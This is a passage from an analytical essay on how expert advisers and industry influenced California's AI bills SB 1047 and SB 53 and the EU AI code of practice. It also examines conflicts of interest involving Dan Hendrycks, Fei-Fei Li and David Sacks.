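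The final text weakens Li's argument because it required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. But it also gave them a duty of care over modified versions of their models, which might have made some reluctant to release models openly. Pelosi used Li's standing in her statement, but that doesn't show that Li changed Pelosi's mind or the governor's.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that followed, reproduces much of his veto message. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public false confidence while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also wanted any Californian law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

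Supporters did not believe the objection about small models. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held that view, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributed the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbyists. Both had supported the vetoed bill, and neither produced direct evidence of another motive.

### The governor's working group

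On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would advise the state on AI rules. Li led the working group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cuéllar later became a trustee and then an executive of Anthropic. The group released a draft in March 2025 and published its final conclusions that June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

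Their theme was "trust but verify", meaning that governments should use companies' expertise but give outsiders the means to check the companies' claims. They favoured public disclosure of safety practices, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They did not argue for or against any bill.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy comes close to what Pielke calls honest brokering. It explains, for example, the drawbacks of defining a "frontier" developer by computing power, company size, test results or number of users. But it covers a fairly narrow range of measures. It does not compare disclosure with licensing, or with the duty of care in SB 1047, so it would have been little help to a legislator who wanted to revive that stronger bill. According to the report, its scope followed the experts' reading of Newsom's request, so the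 governor influenced the advice he received.

Twenty-four named reviewers commented on the draft, including Bengio, Toner and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many predictions about AI. More than 60 people and organisations then sent feedback through a public form, with academia, business and non-profits each contributing at least a quarter of it. The summary of this feedback omits names for privacy, so outsiders can't tell which revisions a company asked for and which a campaign group did.

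The proposal for incident reporting built on earlier advice from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, the federal expert panel. Bommasani and colleagues disclose in a footnote that some of them had also written that advice. A legislator might therefore mistake the federal panel and the state working group for two independent sources of the same idea.

### Four provisions, from the first bill to the final law

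Wiener introduced his second bill, SB 53, in January 2025. The Senate passed it on 28 May (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), after the working group's draft report but before its final one. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener later announced that he was expanding the bill into "a broader effort to boost transparency". The Assembly then added requirements that included published safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to a floor analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

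| Provision | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (2025, law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A duty of reasonable care; a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; for harm, penalties of up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat offences | No view on a duty of care; openness may reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits | No duty of care; up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, to report or to follow one's own framework |
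| Transparency | A published safety plan; a yearly independent audit | Public disclosure, backed by independent verification | Published safety frameworks, and a report on each new model; no audit |
| Incident reporting | Developers report to the attorney general, even if an event only raises the risk of harm | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users; a narrow list of harms at first | Developers report to the emergency services office within 15 days; the public may report too; mostly events that caused harm |
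| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who report violations or unreasonable risks | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks, but not contractors; an anonymous channel inside large companies |

Liability changed most between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its maximum penalty for a first offence was at least $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. More importantly, SB 1047 would have penalised a developer whose model did serious harm, while SB 53 penalises one that fails to publish, to report or to keep its own promises. Newsom's veto had already removed the duty of care, so the working group can't have done so. But the group's silence on the subject probably made the lighter bill easier to defend as the experts' choice.

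The report and the law agree closely on transparency. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the experts' report at length beside the matching provisions, and credits it as the source of the requirement for a report on each new model. But SB 1047 had already required a published safety plan, and Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies were already doing. Independent assessment was a harder test of the experts' influence, because Bommasani and colleagues had called it essential. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September, along with the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

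SB 53's rules on reporting incidents fit the working group's advice in two ways. Members of the public may now report incidents, which SB 1047 did not provide for, and the list of reportable events is much shorter. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would have been reportable under SB 1047 if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, but is reportable under SB 53 only if somebody dies or is injured. The working group had recommended that the state start with a narrow list so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. Industry groups had also pressed for a narrower bill, so legislators would probably have shortened the list whether they listened to the experts, the lobbyists or both.

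Whistleblower protections were already in the vetoed bill, so the working group did not originate them. It did raise the question of whether to cover contractors, noting that wider coverage would give stronger accountability at a higher cost. Legislators left contractors out, so the law does not protect an outside tester who reports a danger.

According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include removing audits, excluding contractors, shortening the list of incidents, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold for "large" developers from $100 million to $500 million. Because the analysis links particular changes to particular objections, it is better evidence of the opponents' influence than anyone has of the working group's.

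Opponents used the report too. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted its warning against defining developers by size, since a small company can build a dangerous model. They quoted it fairly, though legislators did not follow the warning. The three groups also wrote that the working group had warned against the level of disclosure in SB 53, but this claim went further than the text supports. The passage they quoted is about publishing details of specific vulnerabilities, while the provision they disliked requires confidential summaries for a state office. Elsewhere in the report, the working group wrote that companies can give a government sensitive information at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

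CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, appeared in both bills, although the working group treated public computing resources as outside its scope. According to Astral Codex Ten, the idea came from an outside organisation, whose Californian arm co-sponsored SB 53. If that is right, CalCompute is the clearest example here of an outside organisation's idea becoming law. For now, the law only sets up a consortium to plan the cluster, once the legislature provides the money.

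Support in the legislature barely changed between the two bills. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 9 on SB 1047 and, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), 29 to 8 on SB 53. The outcomes differed because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. His stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, applies equally to SB 53, which starts at the same 10²⁶ operations. SB 53's lighter obligations, Anthropic's support and a report Newsom had commissioned probably mattered more to him. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, his signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

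The law's findings cite the report (*California SB 53 September 2025*, California Legislature, 2025), and The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* credits the report with helping to inform the law's passage. Both are consistent with a modest interpretation, that the working group contributed some details and a good deal of credibility. The group allowed Wiener and Newsom to present the second bill as something other than a retreat by Wiener or a reversal by Newsom.

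### Independent chairs in Brussels

California's experts wrote principles for legislators to choose from, whereas independent experts in the European Union wrote the text of a code of practice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail to this code, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk, and Bommasani was a vice-chair of the one on transparency and copyright. The 13 experts published three drafts, took comments from about a thousand participants and finished in July 2025. The Commission kept the power to approve or reject the final code.

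In April 2025 two organisations that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that large AI developers had better access than anyone else to the chairs drafting the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most civil society groups had to make their case in large online meetings and written comments. The two organisations argued that this access had weakened the drafts. The Commission said the developers had separate workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them, and the AI Office promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants. The Act lets the office invite developers to help draw up such codes and gives civil society a supporting role.

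Private workshops give developers an advantage, whatever the reason for holding them, but developers did not necessarily get what they wanted. Meta refused to sign the finished code, and Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The chairs published successive drafts, so outsiders can see what changed between them, but not why a chair agreed to a change.

The European code and SB 53 both call for written safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Some of the resemblance may come from the people involved, since Bommasani was a lead writer of the Californian report and Bengio reviewed its draft. Haas described ideas spreading this way in his work on epistemic communities. Researchers therefore can't count the two texts as independent cases.

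### Evidence in public comments

American federal agencies generally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before deciding. Advisers, companies and members of the public can all submit evidence. Companies with large resources can gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than officials and other commenters can handle, a problem the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. It is one possible route to regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads to policy that serves private interests against the public interest.

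Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in AI policy. They identified 40 dockets (files of comments on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten federal agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. Removing mass-campaign letters and submissions of less than two pages, most of which came from individuals, reduced the number of comments from 13,698 to 2,664. The researchers used an AI model to extract the citations, tested it against documents they had annotated by hand, and compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

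Businesses cited less than every other type of commenter except individuals. In comments of equal length, trade associations made about 1.7 times as many citations as businesses, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities made between 2.1 and 2.4 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blogs. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Around 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. The types of commenter did not differ reliably in how often they cited preprints.

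Businesses did not cite themselves most, although the researchers had expected them to because an earlier study found that pattern in the food industry. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited work from their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade bodies. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

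Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. Businesses cited less technical literature than other commenters did, when they should have cited more if they were overwhelming officials with it. The researchers add that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony.

Their conclusion is sound within its limits, but citations are an imperfect measure of information. A company can describe how its own model behaves without citing anything, and officials may have no other source for that information. Adjusting for length also ignores an obvious way to overwhelm a reader, which is to write more. The researchers could not test whether comments changed any rules, since many of the dockets had not yet produced one. In other areas of regulation, Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues have found that well-resourced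 commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules, although some earlier studies found no such advantage.

The study also applies Pielke's terms more loosely than he does. It classifies civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of sources, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite little. But a campaign group can cite court cases, statistics and research articles in support of a single policy. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment endorses, and that information is needed to tell a broker from an advocate.

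### Why influence is hard to prove

An adviser has influenced a law if the law would have been different without them, but nobody can observe that alternative law. People usually observe a match between what the adviser wanted and what the legislature passed. The more likely the provision was to pass anyway, the weaker the match is as evidence of influence.

Suppose a provision has a 90 per cent chance of passing if the adviser who wants it has influence, and a 75 per cent chance if not. Its passage then raises the odds that the adviser was influential by a factor of only 1.2 (0.90 divided by 0.75). If the provision had a 15 per cent chance without that influence, the factor would be 6. These numbers are invented, but they show why the working group's support for whistleblower protections, which the legislature had already passed once, is almost no evidence of the group's influence. Public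 reporting of incidents is better evidence because it was new, but Wiener's staff could have borrowed that idea from the systems that already collect reports on vaccines.

Politicians can also shape the advice they receive by choosing their advisers. Newsom chose the leaders of the working group, one of whom had publicly criticised SB 1047. If the group then recommended lighter measures and Newsom signed a lighter law, the match may reflect his choice of advisers more than their effect on him. Bommasani and colleagues also discuss SB 1047's transparency rules and cost threshold, so the sponsors of the vetoed bill may have helped to shape SB 53 through the report without being asked.

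Other causes are possible. In 2024, a poll whose wording had been agreed by supporters and opponents of SB 1047 found that Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a similar measure, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. California's working group had been responding to a request from California's governor, not New York's, so some law of this kind may have been coming anyway. But New York's legislators could have read the Californian draft, so this is not the clean comparison between places with and without expert advice that Haas's contributors looked for.

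Claims about industry influence call for the same caution. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture. Official acknowledgement is also weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues report a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to defend their rules in court. A legislature may likewise cite an expert report because it supports what the legislature has already decided.

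Better records would settle some questions about how much advisers influence legislation. Dated drafts with names attached would be the most useful, because readers could see whether a clause appeared after a particular adviser proposed it. Meeting logs would show who had access to officials between drafts. Publishing feedback with contributors' names and the changes that followed would fill the gap that the working group left. Records of what officials thought before they took advice would also help, since a legislator changing position after a briefing is much stronger evidence of influence than a legislator quoting the briefing to support a bill already written.

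For SB 53, the most informative documents would probably be the drafts that Wiener's office circulated between March and July 2025 and whatever Newsom's staff wrote when they advised him to sign. The drafts would show which provisions were added only after the working group published its report. The staff's advice would show whether the report played a part in Newsom's decision or only in his later explanation of it.

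## What counts as a conflict of interest

During the debate over SB 1047, critics accused a leading supporter of the bill of a conflict of interest, and a supporter of the bill pointed to a leading opponent's start-up. A year later, the White House's chief adviser on AI faced a similar accusation. Judging such cases fairly requires a definition that applies equally to people with different views on AI. The most careful definitions come from medicine and engineering.

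### The definition

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed an influential definition of a conflict of interest in medicine in 1993, and a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, adapted it in 2009. The committee's version, set out in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, has three parts: a primary interest, a secondary interest, and circumstances that create a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about the primary one.

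The primary interest is whatever the person's role requires them to put first. For a doctor it is usually the patient's health, and for a government adviser it is the public good. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and the chance to help a friend. Most are respectable, and they become a problem only when they influence a decision more than they should. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than fame or friendship, not because it corrupts people more.

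The definition requires only a risk. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict whenever she decides whether to prescribe its drugs, even if she always decides correctly. If she prescribes a worse drug to raise the share price, she has committed malpractice, which is different and more serious. To say that somebody has a conflict is therefore not to accuse them of misconduct.

The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, puts more emphasis on reliability. He says a conflict exists when someone whose job is to exercise judgement for another person has a tie or interest that makes them less likely to judge correctly. One of his examples, in *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, is a professor who sits on a committee that awards research grants and has applied for one herself. She may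 mark down rival proposals without noticing, or try so hard to be fair that she marks them up, and Davis writes that even the person in this position cannot know whose interest they will serve.

"I acted honestly" is a weak answer to a charge of conflict of interest. Hillary Clinton gave roughly that answer about her work with a foundation that had received donations from foreign governments. According to the Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, Thompson and the political scientist Archon Fung found it inadequate, partly because officials may deceive themselves about their motives. The Institute of Medicine's committee added practical reasons for looking at circumstances rather than motives. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would invade people's privacy. Judging the decision itself is often no easier, because many decisions are close calls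 and the damage from a bad one may come before anyone can tell it was bad.

### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Official codes often divide conflicts into three kinds. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, written for public servants in Victoria, Australia, calls a conflict actual if it exists now and potential if it could foreseeably arise later. It calls a conflict perceived, or apparent, if people could reasonably believe that a private interest might influence the official. For example, a researcher who owns part of an AI testing company has a potential conflict if she may later join a panel that decides which tests the law requires, and an actual conflict once she joins.

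The Institute of Medicine's committee disliked the distinction between actual and perceived conflicts. People may take the distinction to mean that a conflict is actual only once somebody has given in to it. It can also encourage hostile or badly informed observers to treat any suspicious-looking tie as a conflict.

Davis's account avoids both problems. An apparent conflict exists when somebody could reasonably conclude from the available information that there is a conflict. It is merely apparent if the person can clear it up by showing that they don't have the interest, or that there is no reason for it to affect their judgement. A person with an actual conflict has to give up the interest, withdraw from the decision or get the informed consent of whoever relies on their judgement.

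### How serious a conflict is

Conflicts vary in severity. The Institute of Medicine's committee, drawing on Thompson's work, proposed judging severity by how likely the secondary interest is to influence a decision and how much harm would follow if it did.

The likelihood that an interest will influence a decision depends on the interest's value, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much freedom the person has in deciding. Shares in a small company usually matter more than a fee for one talk, because a single good result could multiply the shares' value. Small gifts can matter too, since research suggests they influence people who are unaware of it. The seriousness of the harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews the decision.

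The tests don't produce a score, and fair-minded people could weigh the answers differently. Their main use is to make it harder to condemn a conflict of interest in an opponent while excusing a similar one in an ally, since the same six questions apply to both.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He played a big role in drafting the bill, according to *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024). Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature. Three days later, the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Gray Swan's tools seemed well placed to provide the data that the bill's yearly audits would require. If so, Hendrycks was helping to write a law that would create customers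 for his own company.

Gray Swan (2024) rejected this in a statement on 25 July. The company said that it took no position on the bill, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and had a business model independent of the bill's provisions. It announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Hendrycks also posted on X that he would divest. When he became an adviser to the data-labelling company Scale AI that November, he said that he had no equity in the companies he advised. He added that Scale AI paid him $12 a year and Elon Musk's company xAI paid him $1.

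Gray Swan's denial addresses only the claim about audits, but a safety law can benefit a company that doesn't sell them. SB 1047 would have penalised developers whose models did serious harm, which might have led them to buy more safety products of all kinds. Nobody has shown how much business Gray Swan would have gained. Still, a co-founder with a stake in the company had a financial interest in how strictly the state regulated AI safety, so his conflict of interest was probably actual, though modest, until he gave up the stake.

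His support for the bill also has a good explanation unrelated to money. His organisation had published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, more than a year before Gray Swan's launch. This is evidence that the stake did not create his views, but it doesn't rule out a conflict, because the definition does not depend on his motives. Divesting was the right remedy by Davis's standard, and he announced it within a week of the article, but it could not undo any influence the stake might already have had on the drafting.

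### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune*, co-founded the AI company World Labs. Goldman describes her as part of the technology industry's opposition to the bill, whereas Nancy Pelosi had cited her as California's top AI academic. Both descriptions have some basis, but a legislator who heard only Pelosi's would have no reason to ask about a financial interest.

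That interest was fairly indirect. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it probably would not have applied to a young start-up for some time. The bill could still have affected World Labs, for example if the company relied on open models that other developers became reluctant to release. One of the company's investors, Andreessen Horowitz, was also campaigning against the bill. These are reasons to identify a conflict, but not evidence that it shaped her argument. Many academics with no stake in any company worry about access to open models, because they can't afford to train large models themselves.

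Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell made a more specific complaint in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), an article by Li and 16 others. The article argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching measures. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 17 authors, including Li, had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that included World Labs and Databricks. Casper and colleagues wrote that this failed to meet ethical standards for disclosure in research, since future regulation might affect each company.

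They record only one reply, a disclaimer that appeared on the article in October 2024. It stated that "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation" and that the article gave only their personal views. It did not name the authors or the companies.

The complaint about disclosure is strong. Readers of the disclaimer would learn that some authors had other affiliations, but not whether these were with a charity, a government or a company that stood to gain from lighter regulation. The complaint is much weaker as an objection to the argument of the article, which twelve authors outside the group of five also signed. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single camp. They also raise an objection that is equally strong whatever the authors' financial interests. In their view,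 demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish it.

In September 2024, Governor Newsom chose Li to help lead his working group on frontier AI. Her stake in the company then became a more serious conflict of interest, because she owed the state independent judgement. As an opinion writer, she had been one voice among many, and readers expected her to take a side.

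### David Sacks and the ethics waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the start of Trump's second term. He was an unpaid special government employee, which allowed him to remain a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He helped draft the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, worked to loosen restrictions on AI chip exports, and helped shape a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

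A criminal statute normally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. An ethics waiver permits them to do so, and Sacks received two in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the cryptocurrency waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability", which in practice means policies for a whole industry rather than decisions about one company.

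According to the waivers, Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency positions and were selling their stakes in several large AI companies. Axios (2025) reported in June that these included xAI and Meta. The waivers described his remaining holdings as "not so substantial" as to influence his work for the government. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) analysed his financial disclosures and counted 708 remaining technology investments, held directly or through Craft, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI.

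Of the 449 investments, the AI waiver labelled only 11 as AI interests. Sacks's filings listed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, and the Times added them because they advertise AI products, offer AI services or have AI in their names. The count probably includes some companies for which federal AI policy makes little difference, because so many software companies now advertise AI. But according to the waiver, many of the software companies would eventually use AI in their core business.

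Counting stakes also doesn't show how much money is involved. The public filings omit the value of the remaining AI stakes and the dates of the sales, so outsiders can't tell whether 449 stakes are a large or small interest. The White House said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, over 99 per cent of his holdings in companies that could raise a concern, but that percentage depends on which companies the White House thought could raise one.

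Jessica Hoffman, Sacks's spokeswoman, told the Times that "this conflict of interest narrative is false". She said that Sacks had followed the rules for special government employees, that the Office of Government Ethics had determined which types of AI investment he should sell, and that the job had cost him money. According to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*, his lawyers argued in a letter that Congress had created the post to bring in private-sector experts. They also accused the newspaper of playing down similar conflicts among Democratic appointees. The Times stood by its reporting.

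Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, disagreed in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), calling the documents "sham ethics waivers" because she thought they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks said that the ethics office had approved them and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The Lever noted that Trump had dismissed the office's director a month before the cryptocurrency waiver. The dismissal makes the office's approval less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the staff who reviewed Sacks's holdings made a mistake.

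Much of this argument is about two separate questions, whether Sacks followed the rules and whether he had a conflict of interest. He may have followed every rule and still had a conflict in Thompson's sense, because a waiver makes it lawful to act despite a financial interest but does not remove the interest. He could also have had a conflict even if he lost money on the assets he sold, since government policy could still raise the value of those he kept. Davis's third remedy, informed consent, fits the case best, because the White House knew about the investments and accepted them. But Davis points out, in discussing a state licensing board, that a government also has to answer to the public, and the public didn't have the figures it needed to judge whether the White House was right to accept them.

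The other dispute was about the 130-day limit, which comes to two and a half days a week. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, noted that Sacks had wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of a five-day week would reach the limit, so he could stay within it only if he did no government work in the other half. The ethics office counts any day on which a special government employee does more than trivial work, so a few hours of policy calls from California could count as a full day.

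In September 2025 Warren and seven other lawmakers asked Sacks for a list of the days he had worked. In their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025), they calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. They also quoted the White House's position that only the days he worked as the president's adviser counted. The count matters because special government employees have looser ethics rules than regular officials, and can keep outside pay, on the understanding that their work is temporary.

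Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that he was leaving the post because his time as a special government employee had run out. The Revolving Door Project, which opposes the administration's AI policy, says in *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) that he stayed "well over 130 days after his appointment". That is true, but it does not show that he broke the 130-day limit, which applies to days worked, as Nandita Bose of Reuters explained. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks had not served the 130 days consecutively. A public log of his working days would settle whether he exceeded the limit. Sacks went on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an expert panel that can make recommendations on AI and other technologies.

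### Comparing the three cases

| Test | Hendrycks and SB 1047 | Li and California AI policy | Sacks and federal AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the interest | A co-founder's stake in a new company; none after divestment | A co-founder's interest in a start-up | Hundreds of stakes, of undisclosed value |
| Closeness of the relationship | Co-founder, then unpaid adviser | Co-founder | Partner at the investment firm while in government |
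| Freedom to decide | Helped to draft a bill that others could amend or reject | None as an opinion writer; more as a leader of the working group | Helped to draft and negotiate policy inside the White House |
| Primary interest | Sound advice on preventing catastrophic harm | Sound advice to the public, then to the state | The public good in national policy |
| People affected | AI developers operating in California and anyone their models might harm | The same | The whole country, and foreign buyers of American chips |
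| Independent checks | Legislative votes and the governor's veto | Open debate; outside reviewers for the working group | Ethics officials and the president; little public information |

Sacks's conflict was the most serious of the three, mainly because he had the most power over policy and the fewest public checks on how he used it. Their financial interests are harder to compare. The Institute of Medicine's committee recommended measuring an interest against the typical income of people in the same profession. Because Sacks is a billionaire, dozens of small stakes could matter less to him than shares in one start-up matter to a professor. If his filings had shown that his remaining stakes were worth very little, his conflict might have looked minor despite his influence.

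Whether someone has a conflict of interest doesn't depend on whether SB 1047 was a good bill or whether selling more chips abroad was wise. Steve Bannon, who opposed Sacks's policies, told NPR that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than his conflicts did. Selling his investments would not resolve that objection.

### Whether strong belief is a conflict

The Pirate Wires article also mentioned that the Center for AI Safety was closely associated with effective altruism. Critics of AI safety often treat such an association as a conflict of interest in itself, even when the person has no money at stake.

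1. A conflict exists when a secondary interest creates a risk of undue influence on someone's judgement about a primary duty.
2. Secondary interests include things other than money, such as recognition and friendship.
3. People who have publicly committed themselves to a belief, or who belong to a movement that shares it, would lose some of these things if they changed their minds.
4. The prospect of that loss can influence judgement as much as money can.
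5. Strong belief and membership of a movement are therefore conflicts of interest, and institutions should manage them as they manage financial ones.

The first two premises follow from the Institute of Medicine's definition. *Beyond Money*, an article about doctors who refuse on moral grounds to provide treatments such as abortion, gives some support to the fourth premise. It argues that moral commitments may be a stronger source of conflict than money, because they involve a person's sense of integrity and their standing among people who share their beliefs. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, likewise argue that non-financial interests strongly influence behaviour and are often hard to separate from financial ones. For example, a scientist with a better reputation may get better-paid work.

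Most published opinion in medicine favours counting non-financial interests as conflicts of interest. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, reviewed 206 articles and found that 96 per cent took this view. That support is weaker than the percentage suggests, because nearly half the articles were editorials, letters and other commentary, and only six discussed an instance of such a conflict in research or publication. People who think the idea is confused may also be less likely to write about it.

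Some institutions already have rules that cover personal interests other than money. NICE, the British body that writes clinical guidelines, has had such a code. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, the interests it covers include a clear opinion reached through research, a public statement that could reasonably seem prejudicial, and office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter. Under a similar code for AI, Yoshua Bengio would have had to declare his signatures on open letters before chairing the International AI Safety Report, and Arvind Narayanan would have had to declare his published scepticism about predictions of AI risk before reviewing California's draft report.

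Bero and Grundy (2016) think this approach is a mistake. Their paper, *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, begins with a 2005 Scottish court case in which a lifelong smoker sued Imperial Tobacco. The company paid its expert witnesses well, while the smoker's experts worked for free. The judge decided that the unpaid experts were more biased because they had devoted their careers to the subject.

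Bero and Grundy propose three rules of thumb for telling a conflict from an ordinary interest. First, a conflict can in principle be eliminated. An investigator can sell shares, but can't shed their training or convictions in the same way. Second, a conflict pushes judgement in a consistent direction. Industry funding tends to produce results that favour the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a debate. Third, a conflict can affect far more than one person, as when tobacco companies' money distorted a whole body of research on second-hand smoke. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships can also create conflicts, although the effects usually stay local.

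They also warn that a rule that looks neutral can remove critics and leave supporters in place. They cite an analysis of cases in which experts had to stand aside from US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every case led to a decision that favoured industry, and none of the excluded experts had supported the product under review.

This is a strong objection to counting belief as a conflict. It is also hard to see why a belief about AI should be a secondary interest. If an adviser concludes that advanced AI could kill many people and recommends strict regulation, that conclusion is part of the work the government asked for. So is the conclusion of an adviser who studies the evidence and decides that the danger is exaggerated. Excluding both advisers would leave the decision to people who know less, since, as Bauer and colleagues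 note, the experts with the fewest such interests also tend to have the least expertise.

AI policy has no agreed primary interest as specific as a patient's health. Wiersma and colleagues doubt that interests have a fixed ranking even in medicine, where doctors also have duties to research, colleagues and employers. One AI adviser may give priority to preventing catastrophe, another to economic growth and a third to fair treatment by automated systems. Each may be serving the public good as they understand it, so calling any of these priorities a secondary interest means taking a side in the policy debate.

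Bero and Grundy's own rules give less reason to exclude membership of a movement from conflicts of interest than to exclude belief. People can resign from an organisation more easily than they can give up a belief. The direction of influence may be predictable, because a group that exists to reduce extinction risk will seldom reward a member for concluding that the risk is negligible. A movement with rich donors can also spread its views widely, much as a corporate sponsor can.

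A conflict of interest depends on how much a person would lose by changing their mind. A tenured professor who decided she had been wrong about AI risk might face some embarrassment. A young researcher whose salary, next grant and housemates all come from the same community could lose much more, as could an engineer at a start-up whose colleagues all expect regulation to ruin the company. In the last two cases, the conflict comes from the job, the grant and the friendships, which the person should declare. Their opinion about AI is not an additional conflict.

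New Zealand law also treats financial and non-financial conflicts differently. According to the country's Office of the Auditor-General, the law does not automatically presume bias when an official has a conflict but no money at stake. The office adds that such a conflict can still be as serious as a financial one, depending on how close the official is to the other party and how much the decision would affect that party.

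When the concern is a person's beliefs, Bero and Grundy recommend including people with opposing views rather than removing those with strong views. California's working group did something similar when it sought comments on its draft from both Bengio and Narayanan.

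## When the funder has an interest

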